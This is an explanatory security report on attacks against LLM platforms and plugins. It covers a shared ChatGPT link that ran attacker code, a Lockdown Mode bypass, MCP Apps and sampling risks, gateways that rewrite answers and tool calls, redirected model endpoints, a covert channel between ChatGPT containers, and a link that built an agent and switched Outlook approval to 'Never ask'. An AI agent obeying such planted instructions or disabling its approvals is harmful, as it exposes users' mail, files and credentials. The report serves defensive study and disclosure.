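The researchers' script fetched the list of the user's recent conversations, opened a private one she had never shared, and sent an excerpt to an outside server. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT* that it also read her session token. The script could call the same internal services that ChatGPT's own page uses, so it did not have to copy text off the screen.

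In the most reliable version, the user had to click the Preview button once. The researchers later made the Preview open automatically, so that opening the link was enough. They reproduced the automatic version three times in a separate account, and the script signaled that it was running about 4.5 seconds after the page opened.

The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) notes that Parameter ran the private-chat test between separate accounts, not against real users, and reported no use of the flaw by attackers.

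Parameter reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme on October 18. Within three days, OpenAI had reproduced it and raised its severity from P2 to P1, the most serious category. By October 26, both versions of ChatGPT's website then in use rejected the messages the attack relied on. OpenAI paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious".

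Cornelißen and The Hacker News explain the cause slightly differently. Cornelißen counts the exception for YouTube among three small weaknesses that combined to make the attack possible. The Hacker News treats it as the attackers' last workaround, because the Preview could still have inserted HTML into the main page without it. The Hacker News account is more useful for deciding what to fix, because an attacker who can insert HTML might display a false notice that appears to come from ChatGPT, even without running a script.

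### What a script in the main page can do

A travel page that stays in its frame has access to what the platform has passed to it and what the user does inside the frame. It can draw only within that frame. A script that runs as chatgpt.com has the same access as ChatGPT's own page. According to Goyal, this means it can take any action on the site that the user could, including reading her files and changing her account.

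That access weakens the platform's permission prompts. If the assistant asks for approval before sending an email, and the prompt appears in the same page, a script in that page could click the approval button. Parameter did not demonstrate this, but it follows from the control they obtained.

The script could also rewrite the model's answers. Suppose a user asks for a hotel's bank details so that she can pay a deposit, and the model finds the correct ones in her mail. The script could replace the account number on the screen without changing its typeface or position.

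This kind of change affects only the copy in the user's browser. The platform still holds the original conversation, so reloading the page would bring back the correct number unless the script ran again. The model also works from the original, so if the user asked it to repeat the details, the real number would appear unless the script altered that answer too. An attacker can avoid this inconsistency by altering an answer that the user is likely to act on immediately.

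### Why the case matters for plugins

The finished attack used no plugin, but in the first working version, a ChatGPT app controlled by the researchers sent the messages to MathLive, so the victim would have had to connect or call the app first. Goyal did not consider this a convincing real-world attack.

The researchers next put the code in an HTML file attached to a conversation. ChatGPT opened the file in the same kind of sandboxed Preview, but the shared conversation included only the attachment, not the earlier graph. Without the graph, MathLive never loaded and nothing received the messages. The researchers solved this by placing both the graph and the HTML directly in the conversation.

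The attack was easier to spread without an app, since anyone can send a link. But before the fix, a dishonest developer, or someone who had broken into an honest developer's server, could still have tried the same attack through an app on people who already used it, if a graph had loaded MathLive into the page.

Reviewing plugins more carefully would not have removed the underlying flaw, which was in a library that OpenAI had added to its own page for an unrelated purpose. A frame around a plugin's page protects the surrounding page only if the code that handles the frame's messages is secure, including third-party code whose authors may never have expected messages from a hostile page.

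### The bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A few weeks earlier, on September 18, 2026, OpenAI had fixed a different flaw in the same feature. Researchers at the security company Check Point had found that a previewed page could send data out of ChatGPT even in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing connections to make data theft by prompt injection harder. The details became public in November.

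According to Check Point's explanation in The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT ran previewed pages in nested sandboxed frames and replaced the browser's normal function for opening windows so that it could intercept their attempts to open new ones. But the sandbox still permitted new windows and let them escape its restrictions. A page could create another frame inside itself, where the function had not been replaced, and open a window from there. It could then use that window to send information to an outside server.

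OpenAI had thus blocked the action in one place but left the permission for it on. Turning the permission off would have stopped the new window from opening, wherever the request came from.

In ChatGPT's desktop application, the theft required no click from the user. *ChatGPTs ekstra sikkerhed er usikker* (Allan, 2026) reports that the researchers' demonstration used a custom chatbot with malicious instructions, and that the user did not have to approve the transfer. Check Point also named a crafted prompt and a shared chat as ways to deliver the page. None of these is a plugin, but a plugin's response can influence what the model writes, so a hostile plugin might have got the model to produce such a page.

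The attacker controlled the new window's title and contents, and the window carried ChatGPT's icon. The researchers also used it to show a false update notice, which a criminal could have linked to malware.

Check Point's account suggests that the Lockdown Mode bypass could expose only the current conversation. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* described it as giving access to the user's entire chat history. The sandbox kept previewed pages away from the application's stored data, so the stolen text presumably reached the page through the model, which had the current conversation in its context when it wrote the HTML. Check Point told The Hacker News that Parameter's flaw was separate and let code outside the sandbox make requests to ChatGPT on the victim's behalf. Parameter's attack could also open the victim's other conversations.

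### What MCP Apps requires of a platform

With MCP Apps, a plugin's developer supplies the page. The plugin declares the page's template in advance, along with the tool it belongs to. When the model calls that tool, the platform displays the template and passes it the tool's inputs and results. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* explains that declaring templates early lets the platform inspect them before anything runs.

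The *SEP-1865* specification (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) requires the platform to use some protections to contain these pages and leaves others to the platform's discretion.

| Protection | Status |
|---|---|
| Show every plugin page in a sandboxed frame | Required |
| Place a further frame with a different origin between the page and the chat window | Required if the platform is itself a web page |
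| Block connections to addresses that the plugin has not declared | Required |
| Refuse a page's calls to tools that the plugin reserves for the model | Required |
| Warn the user when a page needs outside addresses | Recommended |
| Mark clearly where the plugin's page begins and ends | Recommended |
| Ask the user before a page adds a message to the conversation | Optional |
| Ask the user before passing on a page's tool call | Optional |
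| Show the user what a page adds to the model's context | Optional |

The intermediate frame must have a different origin from the chat window because the specification allows the frame to run scripts and keep its own origin. If the two shared an origin, those scripts could access the main page.

The rule on addresses gives less protection than it seems to, because the plugin writes the list of allowed addresses. A hostile travel company can list its own server, and its page can also send the company data by calling the plugin's tools. The platform may impose a stricter list but does not have to. The rule is more useful against a stranger who gets a script into an honest plugin's page, because that script cannot connect directly to the stranger's server.

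According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, sandboxed plugin pages cannot "escape their container", so a platform can display them without fully trusting the developer. ChatGPT's Preview relied on the same combination of a separate origin and a sandboxed frame, but Parameter got past it. A specification for plugin pages cannot rule out a carelessly written message listener elsewhere in the platform's window.

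### What a plugin's page may do without escaping

Even a contained page can ask the platform to add a message to the conversation in the user's role, and the specification recommends that the platform keep that role when it passes the message on. The model would then receive the plugin developer's words as though the user had typed them. Companies train models to give a user's instructions more weight than a plugin's response, so such a message could be more effective for prompt injection than a tool description. This risk is inferred from the specification, not from a demonstrated attack, and a platform can prevent it by asking the user before it adds the message.

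A page may also add text to the model's context without starting a new exchange. Model Context Protocol's launch announcement describes this as a way to "quietly update the model's context for later". The seat map uses this to tell the model which seat the user chose. A hostile page could use the same feature to leave instructions that take effect when the user next types something.

PPC Land reports that an action in a plugin's page goes through the same audit and consent path as an ordinary tool call. This protects the user well if the platform asks for the user's consent before each call. However, the specification lets the platform decide whether to ask, so the action may only be logged.

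The user and the model may receive different information. A plugin can return one set of data for the page and separate text for the model, which keeps details that only the page needs out of the model's context. The travel plugin could therefore show the user a fare of €90 while sending the model a fare of €900, or display a false warning without sending it to the model. Unless the user mentioned the warning, the model could not correct it.

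Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that a contained page can still mislead people, and advise platforms to make the page's edges obvious. Other parts of the specification work against this advice by letting the platform share its fonts and colours with the page so that the two match, and by letting the plugin request that the page appear without a border.

### Scripts that reach other users

The attacks so far in this section start with someone who controls the page or the shared conversation. Kale predicts an attack in which the plugin is benign and the attacker is another of its users. Security engineers call this stored cross-site scripting, because the attacker's script is stored in a database until somebody views it.

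In the running example, the attacker would submit a hotel review that contains a script, and the travel plugin would save it like any other review. When another user asked about the hotel, the plugin's page would display the hotel's reviews. If the page treated them as HTML instead of plain text, the script would run in that user's conversation, and in the conversation of anyone else who looked at the hotel.

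Two of the protections in MCP Apps would probably not stop this attack. Inspecting the template in advance would not reveal the script, because the script is in a review that arrives later with the data. The standard content security policy for plugin pages also allows code written directly into the page. ChatGPT's main page blocks such code, which is why Parameter had to go through YouTube. The plugin's developer would have to prevent the attack by displaying reviews only as text.

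Once running, the script could do anything the travel page could do. It could show a fake payment form, or use the plugin's tools to cancel the user's booking if the platform did not ask her first. The sandbox would keep it from reading the rest of the conversation or rewriting the model's answers.

Kale accepts that the sandbox limits a full takeover but points out that the surrounding application often has access to source code, command lines, files and every other connected plugin. To reach any of these, the script would need help from outside its frame. It might send the conversation a message in the user's name, which the model might then act on, or exploit a flaw in the main page like the one in MathLive. Parameter showed that such an escape was possible in ChatGPT. The full sequence, from a stored review to another user's files, is still a prediction.

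## How an attacker can speak as the model

A script in the chat window can change a correct answer after the model has written it, but an attacker can also interfere earlier. Take again the user who asks for her hotel's bank details. An attacker could get a false account number in front of her in four ways:

- Steering the model: text from a plugin misleads the model, which writes the wrong number itself.
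- Altering the answer: the model writes the correct number, and the attacker's software changes it on the way to her.
- Replacing the model: her platform sends the question to the attacker's server, which writes the answer.
- Forging the request: the model receives a message in her name, or in the platform's, saying that the hotel has changed banks.

When an attacker forges a request, the model mistakes it for the user's. The user then trusts the model's honest reply, even though it answers something she never said.

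| Form | Access needed | Reliability | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the model | Text that the model reads | Varies with the model, from 0.4% to 99.7% in the tool poisoning tests | The conversation record holds the injected text and the false answer |
| Altering the answer | A script in the chat window, or control of a gateway or of the machine running the platform | High, because no model has to obey | The screen or the platform's record differs from what the model wrote |
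| Replacing the model | The ability to change the address to which the platform sends requests | High, if the attacker's answers are believable | The new address in settings and network logs |
| Forging the request | A feature that lets a plugin write messages, or control of a gateway | Varies with the model, which gives a user's words more weight than a plugin's | A message in the request that the user may never see |

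*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared steering a model through prompt injection with altering its answer, using ASB, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. Changing one field of the answer misdirected the agent while still letting it complete the user's request in 89.1% of tasks, versus 42.6% for prompt injection.

Where an attacker alters an answer also affects who can discover the change. A script that alters it in the chat window leaves the platform's saved conversation correct. If a gateway changes the number, the platform saves the wrong one and sends it back to the model in the conversation history with the next question. The model may then repeat the attacker's number when the user asks it to check. In that case, only the provider's logs, if it keeps them, would show what the model wrote.

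### Sending the platform to another model

A program that uses a model over the internet needs the address of the provider's service and an API key, a string that identifies the paying customer. Many programs let the user change the address so that she can use her employer's gateway or a model on her own computer. Luo and colleagues examined 25 popular interactive applications and found that 23 accepted the user's own key or an address she chose.

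Whoever controls the address receives every prompt and usually the key. The attacker's server can invent answers, or it can forward each request to the real model and change only the replies that matter to the attack. Forwarding is harder to notice because the assistant keeps its usual knowledge and style. ChatGPT's and Claude's own websites don't let users change this address, so the danger is mainly to developers' tools and to platforms that organisations run themselves.

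Check Point found that a hostile project could redirect Claude Code in this way. Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the project folder, so that everyone on a team works with the same ones. Anyone who can contribute to the project can edit that file. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe what followed from letting it set the address of Anthropic's service:

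1. The attacker publishes a project whose settings name the attacker's server.
2. A developer downloads the project and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code sends several opening requests to that server, which include the project's file names and the developer's API key.
4. Claude Code asks the developer whether she trusts the project.

The attacker already had the key when the question appeared. They could use it to run up charges and to reach files that the developer's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace. Anthropic's service blocked downloads of uploaded files but allowed downloads of files that Claude had created, so the researchers had Claude copy an uploaded file and then downloaded the copy.

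Check Point demonstrated the theft of the key but not false answers, which the same redirection would also have allowed. Backslash Security points out that the attacker's server can reply just as Anthropic's does, and that Claude Code's output doesn't show which server answered.

Anthropic fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-21852) on December 28, 2025, two months after Check Point reported it. Claude Code now sends no requests until the developer confirms that she trusts the project. GCVE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) lists versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable. The fix changed when Claude Code connects, so if a developer approves a hostile project, it may still connect to the attacker's server.

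This attack used a project file, not a plugin. But a local plugin could write the same setting, which might remain after the user removed the plugin.

A similar flaw affected LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. Noma Security described the flaw in June 2025 and named it AgentSmith. It was in the Prompt Hub, LangSmith's public library, where people share prompts and ready-made agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), a shared agent could come with a malicious proxy (a server that relays traffic) already configured. When someone adopted the agent and ran it, their requests went through the attacker's machine. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* lists OpenAI keys, uploaded files and voice inputs among the data at risk. *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025)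 reports that Noma's demonstration also included "impersonating a LLM".

LangChain had fixed the flaw the previous November, within eight days of hearing about it. According to BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*, the fix consisted of warnings that appear on the description page of an agent with its own proxy and when a user copies the agent. LangChain said the flaw affected only users who chose to interact with malicious public prompts. This is a weak defence, because the library exists to let people run agents made by strangers.

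Warnings on a web page also don't protect a program that fetches prompts automatically. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* describes a 2026 flaw in LangSmith's developer kit that let a shared prompt configure the application's connection to its model, including the address. An attacker with one stolen LangSmith key could have planted such a prompt in the user's own organisation, and the kit would have loaded it without any additional warning.

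Users of Open WebUI, a chat platform that organisations can run on their own servers, knew they were connecting to an outside model. The platform's Direct Connections feature lets a user add any model server that follows OpenAI's message format. Simonovich (2026), in *Vulnerability Discovered in Open WebUI Enables Account Takeover and Remote Code Execution*, found that such a server could include an "execute" event in the stream of data that carried its answer, and that Open WebUI's chat page ran the event's contents as a script.

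The script could copy the user's access token and send it to the attacker, who could then open the user's past chats and documents. If the user had permission to create tools, the attacker could also use the token to run programs on the organisation's server. One message to the false model was enough to start the attack. Simonovich imagines a colleague passing on the address of a "local" model, or an online community recommending a free alternative to GPT-4, but reports no real victims.

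An attacker posing as a model could do much more than write false answers, because Open WebUI treated part of an answer as code. Direct Connections is off by default, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-64496 Detail*. Open WebUI's developers fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-64496) in version 0.6.35, after an incomplete first attempt.

### Gateways that change answers

An attacker who runs a gateway doesn't need to change anyone's settings, because customers enter the gateway's address themselves. Many buy access from resellers because it is cheaper than the provider's own service or because the provider doesn't serve their region.

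In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 gateways, which they call routers. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine gateways, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into answers. Seventeen used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. These were real attacks by working services, although the accounts and the money belonged to the researchers.

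About 2% of the gateways injected code and 4% used the credentials. The true figures could be higher, because a gateway can work normally until a chosen trigger occurs, such as a certain keyword or number of requests. The researchers found two gateways with such triggers.

An honest operator may forward requests to a dishonest one. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that a request can travel through several gateways, each able to read and change it, while the customer knows only the first. To test how easily traffic could reach an attacker, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key and set up weakly protected decoys. Others used the leaked key to generate 100 million tokens, the word fragments providers bill by. The decoys handled two billion more and exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In 401 sessions, Codex was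 already running in a mode that does not ask the user to approve its actions.

Faults in a gateway's software can have the same effect as a dishonest operator, as attackers showed when they compromised LiteLLM. Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* covers eleven security advisories for LiteLLM, including one for a flaw that let any logged-in user make the program send out the provider keys it held.

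A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 gateways that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers screened 3,332 answers to harmless requests about code and software setup, and confirmed no injections. Four gateways returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The study doesn't establish what caused those calls.

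The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues chose services with an English interface that accepted a credit card or PayPal, which excludes part of the market that Liu and colleagues sampled. Their harmless requests might also not have triggered a malicious gateway that attacks only under certain conditions. If 2.1% of these services injected code, as in the earlier sample, a group of 20 would include no service that did so about 65% of the time.

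A gateway can also impersonate a model by selling a cheaper one under its name. Wu and colleagues flagged nine of the 20 services because their answers to knowledge questions differed from those of the official service. Seven of the nine were among the ten that charged less than the official price. With so few services, the link to price could be chance (p = 0.07). Changed instructions or stored answers could also have caused the differences, so the test does not prove that any gateway swapped the model.

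### How MCP let plugins ask the model for text

Gateways can change requests as well as answers. MCP gave plugins a more limited way to put words in the user's name, through a feature called sampling. Normally the host sends requests to the plugin, but with sampling the plugin asks the host for text from the user's model. The travel plugin could use it to summarise 300 hotel reviews without its developer paying for a model:

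1. The assistant calls the travel plugin.
2. The plugin answers that it needs the model first, and supplies messages for it. It can also supply a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions.
3. The host shows the request to the user, who can approve or change it.
4. The model writes the summary, and the host returns it to the plugin.

Each message has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", and the plugin fills in both the role and the text. The plugin can therefore send the model a question labelled as the user's that she never typed. It could also include made-up earlier replies labelled as the model's. The user's review at the third step is the main safeguard, but it works only if the host shows her the whole request and she reads it.

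Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used sampling to attack a widely used coding assistant, which it did not name. The researchers built a plugin that summarised code as promised but added hidden instructions to the text it sent the model. In one test, the model also wrote a story that the user had not asked for. The user would have paid for about 1,000 extra words without seeing them, because the assistant condensed the plugin's output before displaying it. Other assistants might have shown the story.

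Another test made the model include an instruction in its reply. The reply became part of the conversation, so the assistant answered later questions in pirate speak. In the last test, the hidden text made the model call a tool that saved a file on the user's computer. The assistant mentioned the file in the middle of the summary, where few people would notice.

These tests show that a plugin can attack through sampling, but not that it needs sampling to do so. The plugin could also have sent the pirate instruction in an ordinary response. The hostile plugin supplied the tool that saved the file, and a local plugin can write files without asking a model. The result would matter more if the tool belonged to another plugin, as Unit 42 says it could. Stealing paid model time depends more directly on sampling.

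MCP's maintainers have since decided to retire sampling, mostly for other reasons. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that few clients supported it, that it was hard to implement correctly, and that a plugin's developer could instead connect directly to a model provider. Van Gent also called sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features in the proposal.

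The July 28, 2026 version of MCP deprecated sampling, meaning it still works but new software should not adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers may remove it as early as the first version released on or after July 28, 2027. Even after removal, a host and a plugin that both use an older version of the protocol can continue to use sampling.

Until then, the July 2026 limit on when a plugin may send requests to the client also covers sampling. Earlier versions only recommended that limit, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). An older option that let a plugin ask the host to add context from all the user's other plugins has been listed as deprecated since November 2025.

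### A forged sentence and a forged tool call

A model's answer can contain sentences for the user and tool calls for the platform. Luo and colleagues write the answer as r = (x, c), where x is the text and c is the part that software carries out. An attacker replaces the answer with r′, which contains a different call, c′. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r)

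The software does something other than what the model requested, while everything the user can inspect afterwards looks much the same.

Suppose the user asks her assistant to save the Lisbon itinerary, and an attacker who controls the gateway wants the passport scan in her travel folder. The attacker could forge a sentence that asks her to email the scan to the hotel at a certain address. She would have to read the request, believe it and send the file, and she might wonder why the hotel needs it.

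The gateway would forge a tool call that instructs the file-store plugin to share the folder with an outsider. The orchestration layer checks that the call is correctly formatted and names an existing tool, then sends it to the plugin with the user's access token. Her screen could still show a message that the assistant has saved her itinerary, which may well be true, and the file store's log would show an ordinary request from her assistant.

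If the platform asks the user to approve each change to her files, she has a chance to stop the call. If she has allowed the assistant to act without asking, as in the 401 Codex sessions, software can carry out the attacker's request before anyone reads the answer.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because the gateway changes the answer after the model has finished. The gateway can add a tool call to an answer in which the model refused to act. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) examines whether such changes affect what coding agents do on realistic tasks. Daniel Vaughan's *Router-Side Injection* (2026) describes the methods the study compares. A gateway can replace the whole answer, keep the model's explanation and append a malicious call, or have a language model rewrite the explanation to suit the new call.

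Luo and colleagues' test gateway changed the tool call, then used the victim's key to send the draft back to the victim's own model, which smoothed the wording. The result was in the model's usual style because the model had written it, so a check for unusual phrasing would find nothing wrong.

They tried this on real bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. The model returned a fix, and the gateway made it less secure before the coding agent applied it. In 69.0% of cases, the altered code passed the project's public tests but failed a hidden security test. On APPS, a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. The public tests checked whether the code worked, not whether it was secure, so the developer would have seen passing tests, the usual sign of success.

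Inspecting content catches cruder changes. Crosley reports that a screening method in the study by Liu and colleagues flagged 89.0% of plain injections but only about half of those designed to evade it. Luo and colleagues found that content detectors caught 30% of attacks on coding tasks. A request to share a folder can be what the user wanted, and no one can tell from its content whether the model or a gateway wrote it.

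### Why encryption does not settle who wrote the answer

An encrypted web connection stops outsiders from reading or changing messages. The program also checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the address it was given. If a hostile setting gives it the attacker's address, this check succeeds, because the program has reached the server at that address.

A gateway uses two encrypted connections, one to the user's software and one to the provider. It decrypts each message to decide where to send it, then encrypts it again, so reading messages at the gateway doesn't require breaking the encryption. As Luo and colleagues put it, the user has authorised the gateway to read her messages, and that access also lets it rewrite them.

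Answers usually include the model's name, but a gateway can put any name there. Testing the model's knowledge gives better evidence. Wu and colleagues chose questions that the official model answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong, then compared each gateway's score with the official one. A large gap suggests that something has changed, but it doesn't show what. The results were also unstable, as seven of 35 combinations of gateway and model switched between flagged and unflagged when the researchers repeated the test.

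A dishonest gateway could recognise the questions used to test which model is answering and send only those to the real model. Wu and colleagues also cite GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate the answers that such tests use to identify a stronger one. A gateway that always uses the right model but changes one tool call in a thousand would pass any test of knowledge.

### What signatures and attested hardware could prove

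A provider could supply better proof by digitally signing its answers with a secret key. The user's software would check each signature with the matching public key, and the check would fail if a gateway had changed the signed content. Email providers already use a similar system, called DKIM, to show that a message has not changed since it left the sender's mail service.

Luo and colleagues designed sign-c, a signature scheme for tool calls. Honest gateways often reformat answers, which would invalidate a signature over every character. The provider therefore converts each tool call into a standard form before signing it, so that changing the recipient invalidates the signature but harmless reformatting doesn't. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. It also records which routes should carry signatures, because otherwise a gateway could avoid the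 check by removing them. In tests on a widely used gateway program, sign-c rejected every altered answer and no honest ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time.

The scheme needs providers to cooperate, and so far they have not. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* reports that OpenAI does not sign its answers, and that Anthropic signs Claude's extended thinking blocks but not its text or tool calls. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider offering signed answers that a client could check.

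A valid signature would show that a tool call came unaltered from the provider's service, but not that the model had good reasons for making it. The provider would still sign the call if an instruction in a hotel review had misled the model into sharing the folder. The signature in sign-c covers only what software carries out, so a gateway could still change the bank account number in the text unless the user turned on the scheme's optional message encryption. Even with encryption, a script in the chat window could change the number after the message arrives.

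The gateway's operator could offer a different kind of proof without involving the provider. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program in the enclave. The user's software compares this fingerprint with the fingerprint of code that someone has inspected.

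*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a gateway built on this principle. Its message-handling code, only 851 lines, runs inside the enclave, while logins and billing remain outside. The user's software checks the fingerprint before sending any readable message. AEGIS blocked all four attacks the researchers tried, including altered tool calls and stolen credentials, and added about six milliseconds to each request. According to Xie and colleagues, existing gateways with attestation put larger programs in the enclave, some of which change messages, and the user's software checks the fingerprint only after it has sent its data.

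Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is safe, so somebody still has to read the code. The researchers planted ten faults in AEGIS and had two AI coding assistants look for them. One found eight and the other found all ten. The design also assumes that the enclave hardware is secure, although attackers can sometimes extract secrets from an enclave through physical attacks or by measuring the processor's activity. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages and choose which of its provider accounts handles a request.

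AEGIS would prove that the gateway had passed on the provider's answer unchanged, but not which model the provider had run, because Xie and colleagues assume an honest provider. Wu and colleagues list several methods for checking the model's computation, but these require the provider to take part or to run the model on trusted hardware.

Both kinds of proof work only if the user's software requires them. A program that accepts unsigned answers from an unverified server will also accept the attacker's. The rule requiring proof must therefore be stored where a downloaded project, a shared agent or a plugin cannot change it. In the Claude Code case, the project could change the address of the model's server, and it could have removed a rule kept in the same file just as easily.

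## What attackers gain and what they have done

An attacker who swaps the account number for a hotel deposit steals one payment. The access used to make the swap is usually worth more, because an assistant that can find bank details in the user's email can also find payslips and links for resetting other passwords. Criminals have already sought this kind of access. Most recorded attacks have been thefts of passwords and keys, while researchers have carried out the more elaborate takeovers.

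### What each level of control exposes

The account column in this table assumes the attacker has logged in to the user's LLM platform account. A stolen mailbox token would give the attacker only the user's mail.

| Target | One conversation | One account | The machine running the platform | A shared service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | This conversation, plus any memories or past chats the assistant can look up | All saved conversations | Whatever the machine stores | Everything customers send during the attack, plus any logs |
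| Stored tokens | Usable through the assistant, but not readable | Usable through the platform, but not normally readable | Often readable | Readable if the service keeps them for its customers |
| Mail and files | Whatever the assistant agrees to fetch | Whatever the connected plugins can reach | Connected services, plus the machine's own files | Data from many customers at once |
| Other plugins | The attacker can have the assistant call them | The attacker can add or reconfigure them | The attacker can alter local ones | The attacker can alter calls and results in transit |
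| The host's network | Only what a plugin can reach | Only what a plugin can reach | Open to the attacker's programs | The service provider's network |
| Other customers | Only by sending them messages | Only by sending them messages | Only those whose data the machine holds | Directly exposed |

Suppose the hostile travel plugin has misled the model during the conversation about Lisbon. The plugin's operator can read that conversation and, if the model complies, the user's mail, which can give the operator access to her other accounts. For example, the operator can request a password reset on her airline's website, then have the model send over the link from the reset email. This has to happen while she is still using the conversation, and a permission prompt may interrupt it.

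An attacker who has logged in to her platform account has no such deadline. They can search a year of her conversations, in which she may have discussed her health or pasted in a work contract, and ask her assistant about her email at any hour.

If the attacker can run programs on her laptop, they can try her employer's payroll system whenever she connects to the office network.

Someone who controls a shared gateway may never learn a particular customer's name, because it is more efficient to collect the traffic of thousands of customers and have a program search it for passwords and keys.

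### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT can write small programs and run them in a container, an isolated environment that should have no contact with other users' containers. These programs sometimes need extra software packages. OpenAI did not want to give the containers direct internet access, so it had them fetch packages from an internal store that ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product.

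On September 8, 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research reported in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* that two accounts could exchange messages through this store. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that any container could attach text or other data to an item in the store, and any other container could read it. The researchers split larger files into pieces and reassembled them at the receiving end.

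eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) describes how they turned the store into a means of controlling someone else's assistant:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the victim's session. She might paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation or use a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its configuration.
2. The attacker leaves a task in the package store.
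3. The victim sends an ordinary message. ChatGPT answers it, and also fetches the task and carries it out with her permissions.
4. ChatGPT writes the result to the store, and the attacker's own ChatGPT session collects it.

In the demonstration, the task was to retrieve email from the victim's connected Gmail account. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), her only clue was a label that ChatGPT logged beside the reply after it had read the mail.

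The attacker controlled one conversation, and the Gmail connection was legitimate. Of the three ways to plant the instruction, only the custom GPT was a third-party extension. The store carried commands in and stolen data out. In ShadowLeak, an earlier attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the security company Radware needed its own server to receive the stolen mail. Check Point's version sent nothing to an outside address, so a company monitoring its network for suspicious destinations would have found none.

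OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had shut down the internal service. The shutdown closed the channel but did not make ChatGPT immune to planted instructions. According to medianet, Check Point also said that it had proved the weakness before the activity that led to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and that both cases originated in the same internal service.

Six months earlier, the same company had found another data leak from ChatGPT's code environment. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path from the environment's container to the public internet. A custom GPT with a hidden backdoor could have used this path to copy a user's messages and uploaded files. The researchers could also use it to run commands inside the container remotely.

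### An agent built by a link

OpenAI's Workspace Agents are assistants that employees set up for recurring jobs. An employee describes the job in plain language, and an AI builder writes the agent's instructions and connects it to services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. The agent can then run on a schedule with nobody watching.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger, Part 1* describes a flaw in the builder's web page. The page accepted instructions from its own web address and submitted them as soon as it opened. Anyone could therefore write a link to chatgpt.com that gave the builder orders in the name of whoever clicked it. In the researchers' demonstration, one click had these results:

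1. The builder created an agent and attached the services that the user had already connected to ChatGPT. No sign-in page appeared, because she had approved those connections earlier.
2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent with a set of hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes.
4. It started the agent in Preview Mode. Despite the name, this mode runs an agent on the user's real accounts.

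On each run, the agent checked the user's inbox for emails from the attacker, did what they asked and emailed back the results. The attacker never had to log in to anything. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger, Part 2* lists what the researchers obtained this way. When they asked for a map of the organisation, the agent compiled one from mail, chats, calendars and documents, naming people, projects and Slack channels. When they asked it to look for anything important, it returned the terms of a planned merger, a board presentation that mentioned job cuts, and a list of employees with their pay. They also had it search Slack for passwords, and it found one.

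The agent worked out where to search and what the documents meant, which an ordinary intruder would have had to do without help, and it searched all of these systems together. The password also let the attacker go beyond the original account into a system that the user might never have connected to ChatGPT.

The attack depended on plugins for its effect, since it required at least one connected service, but the attacker did not get in through one. The researchers' instructions told the builder to leave out custom MCP servers. In terms of impersonation, the attacker forged a request.

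Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the address that carried the instructions, and that no one detected any abuse. Zenity had also attributed the flaw to the builder letting the same instructions switch off the approvals meant to restrain them. Removing instructions from the address would not, by itself, prevent instructions that reached the builder another way from switching off those approvals.

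### How an attacker stays in place

To keep control after a conversation ends, an attacker has to leave behind something that the platform or the computer will run or read again.

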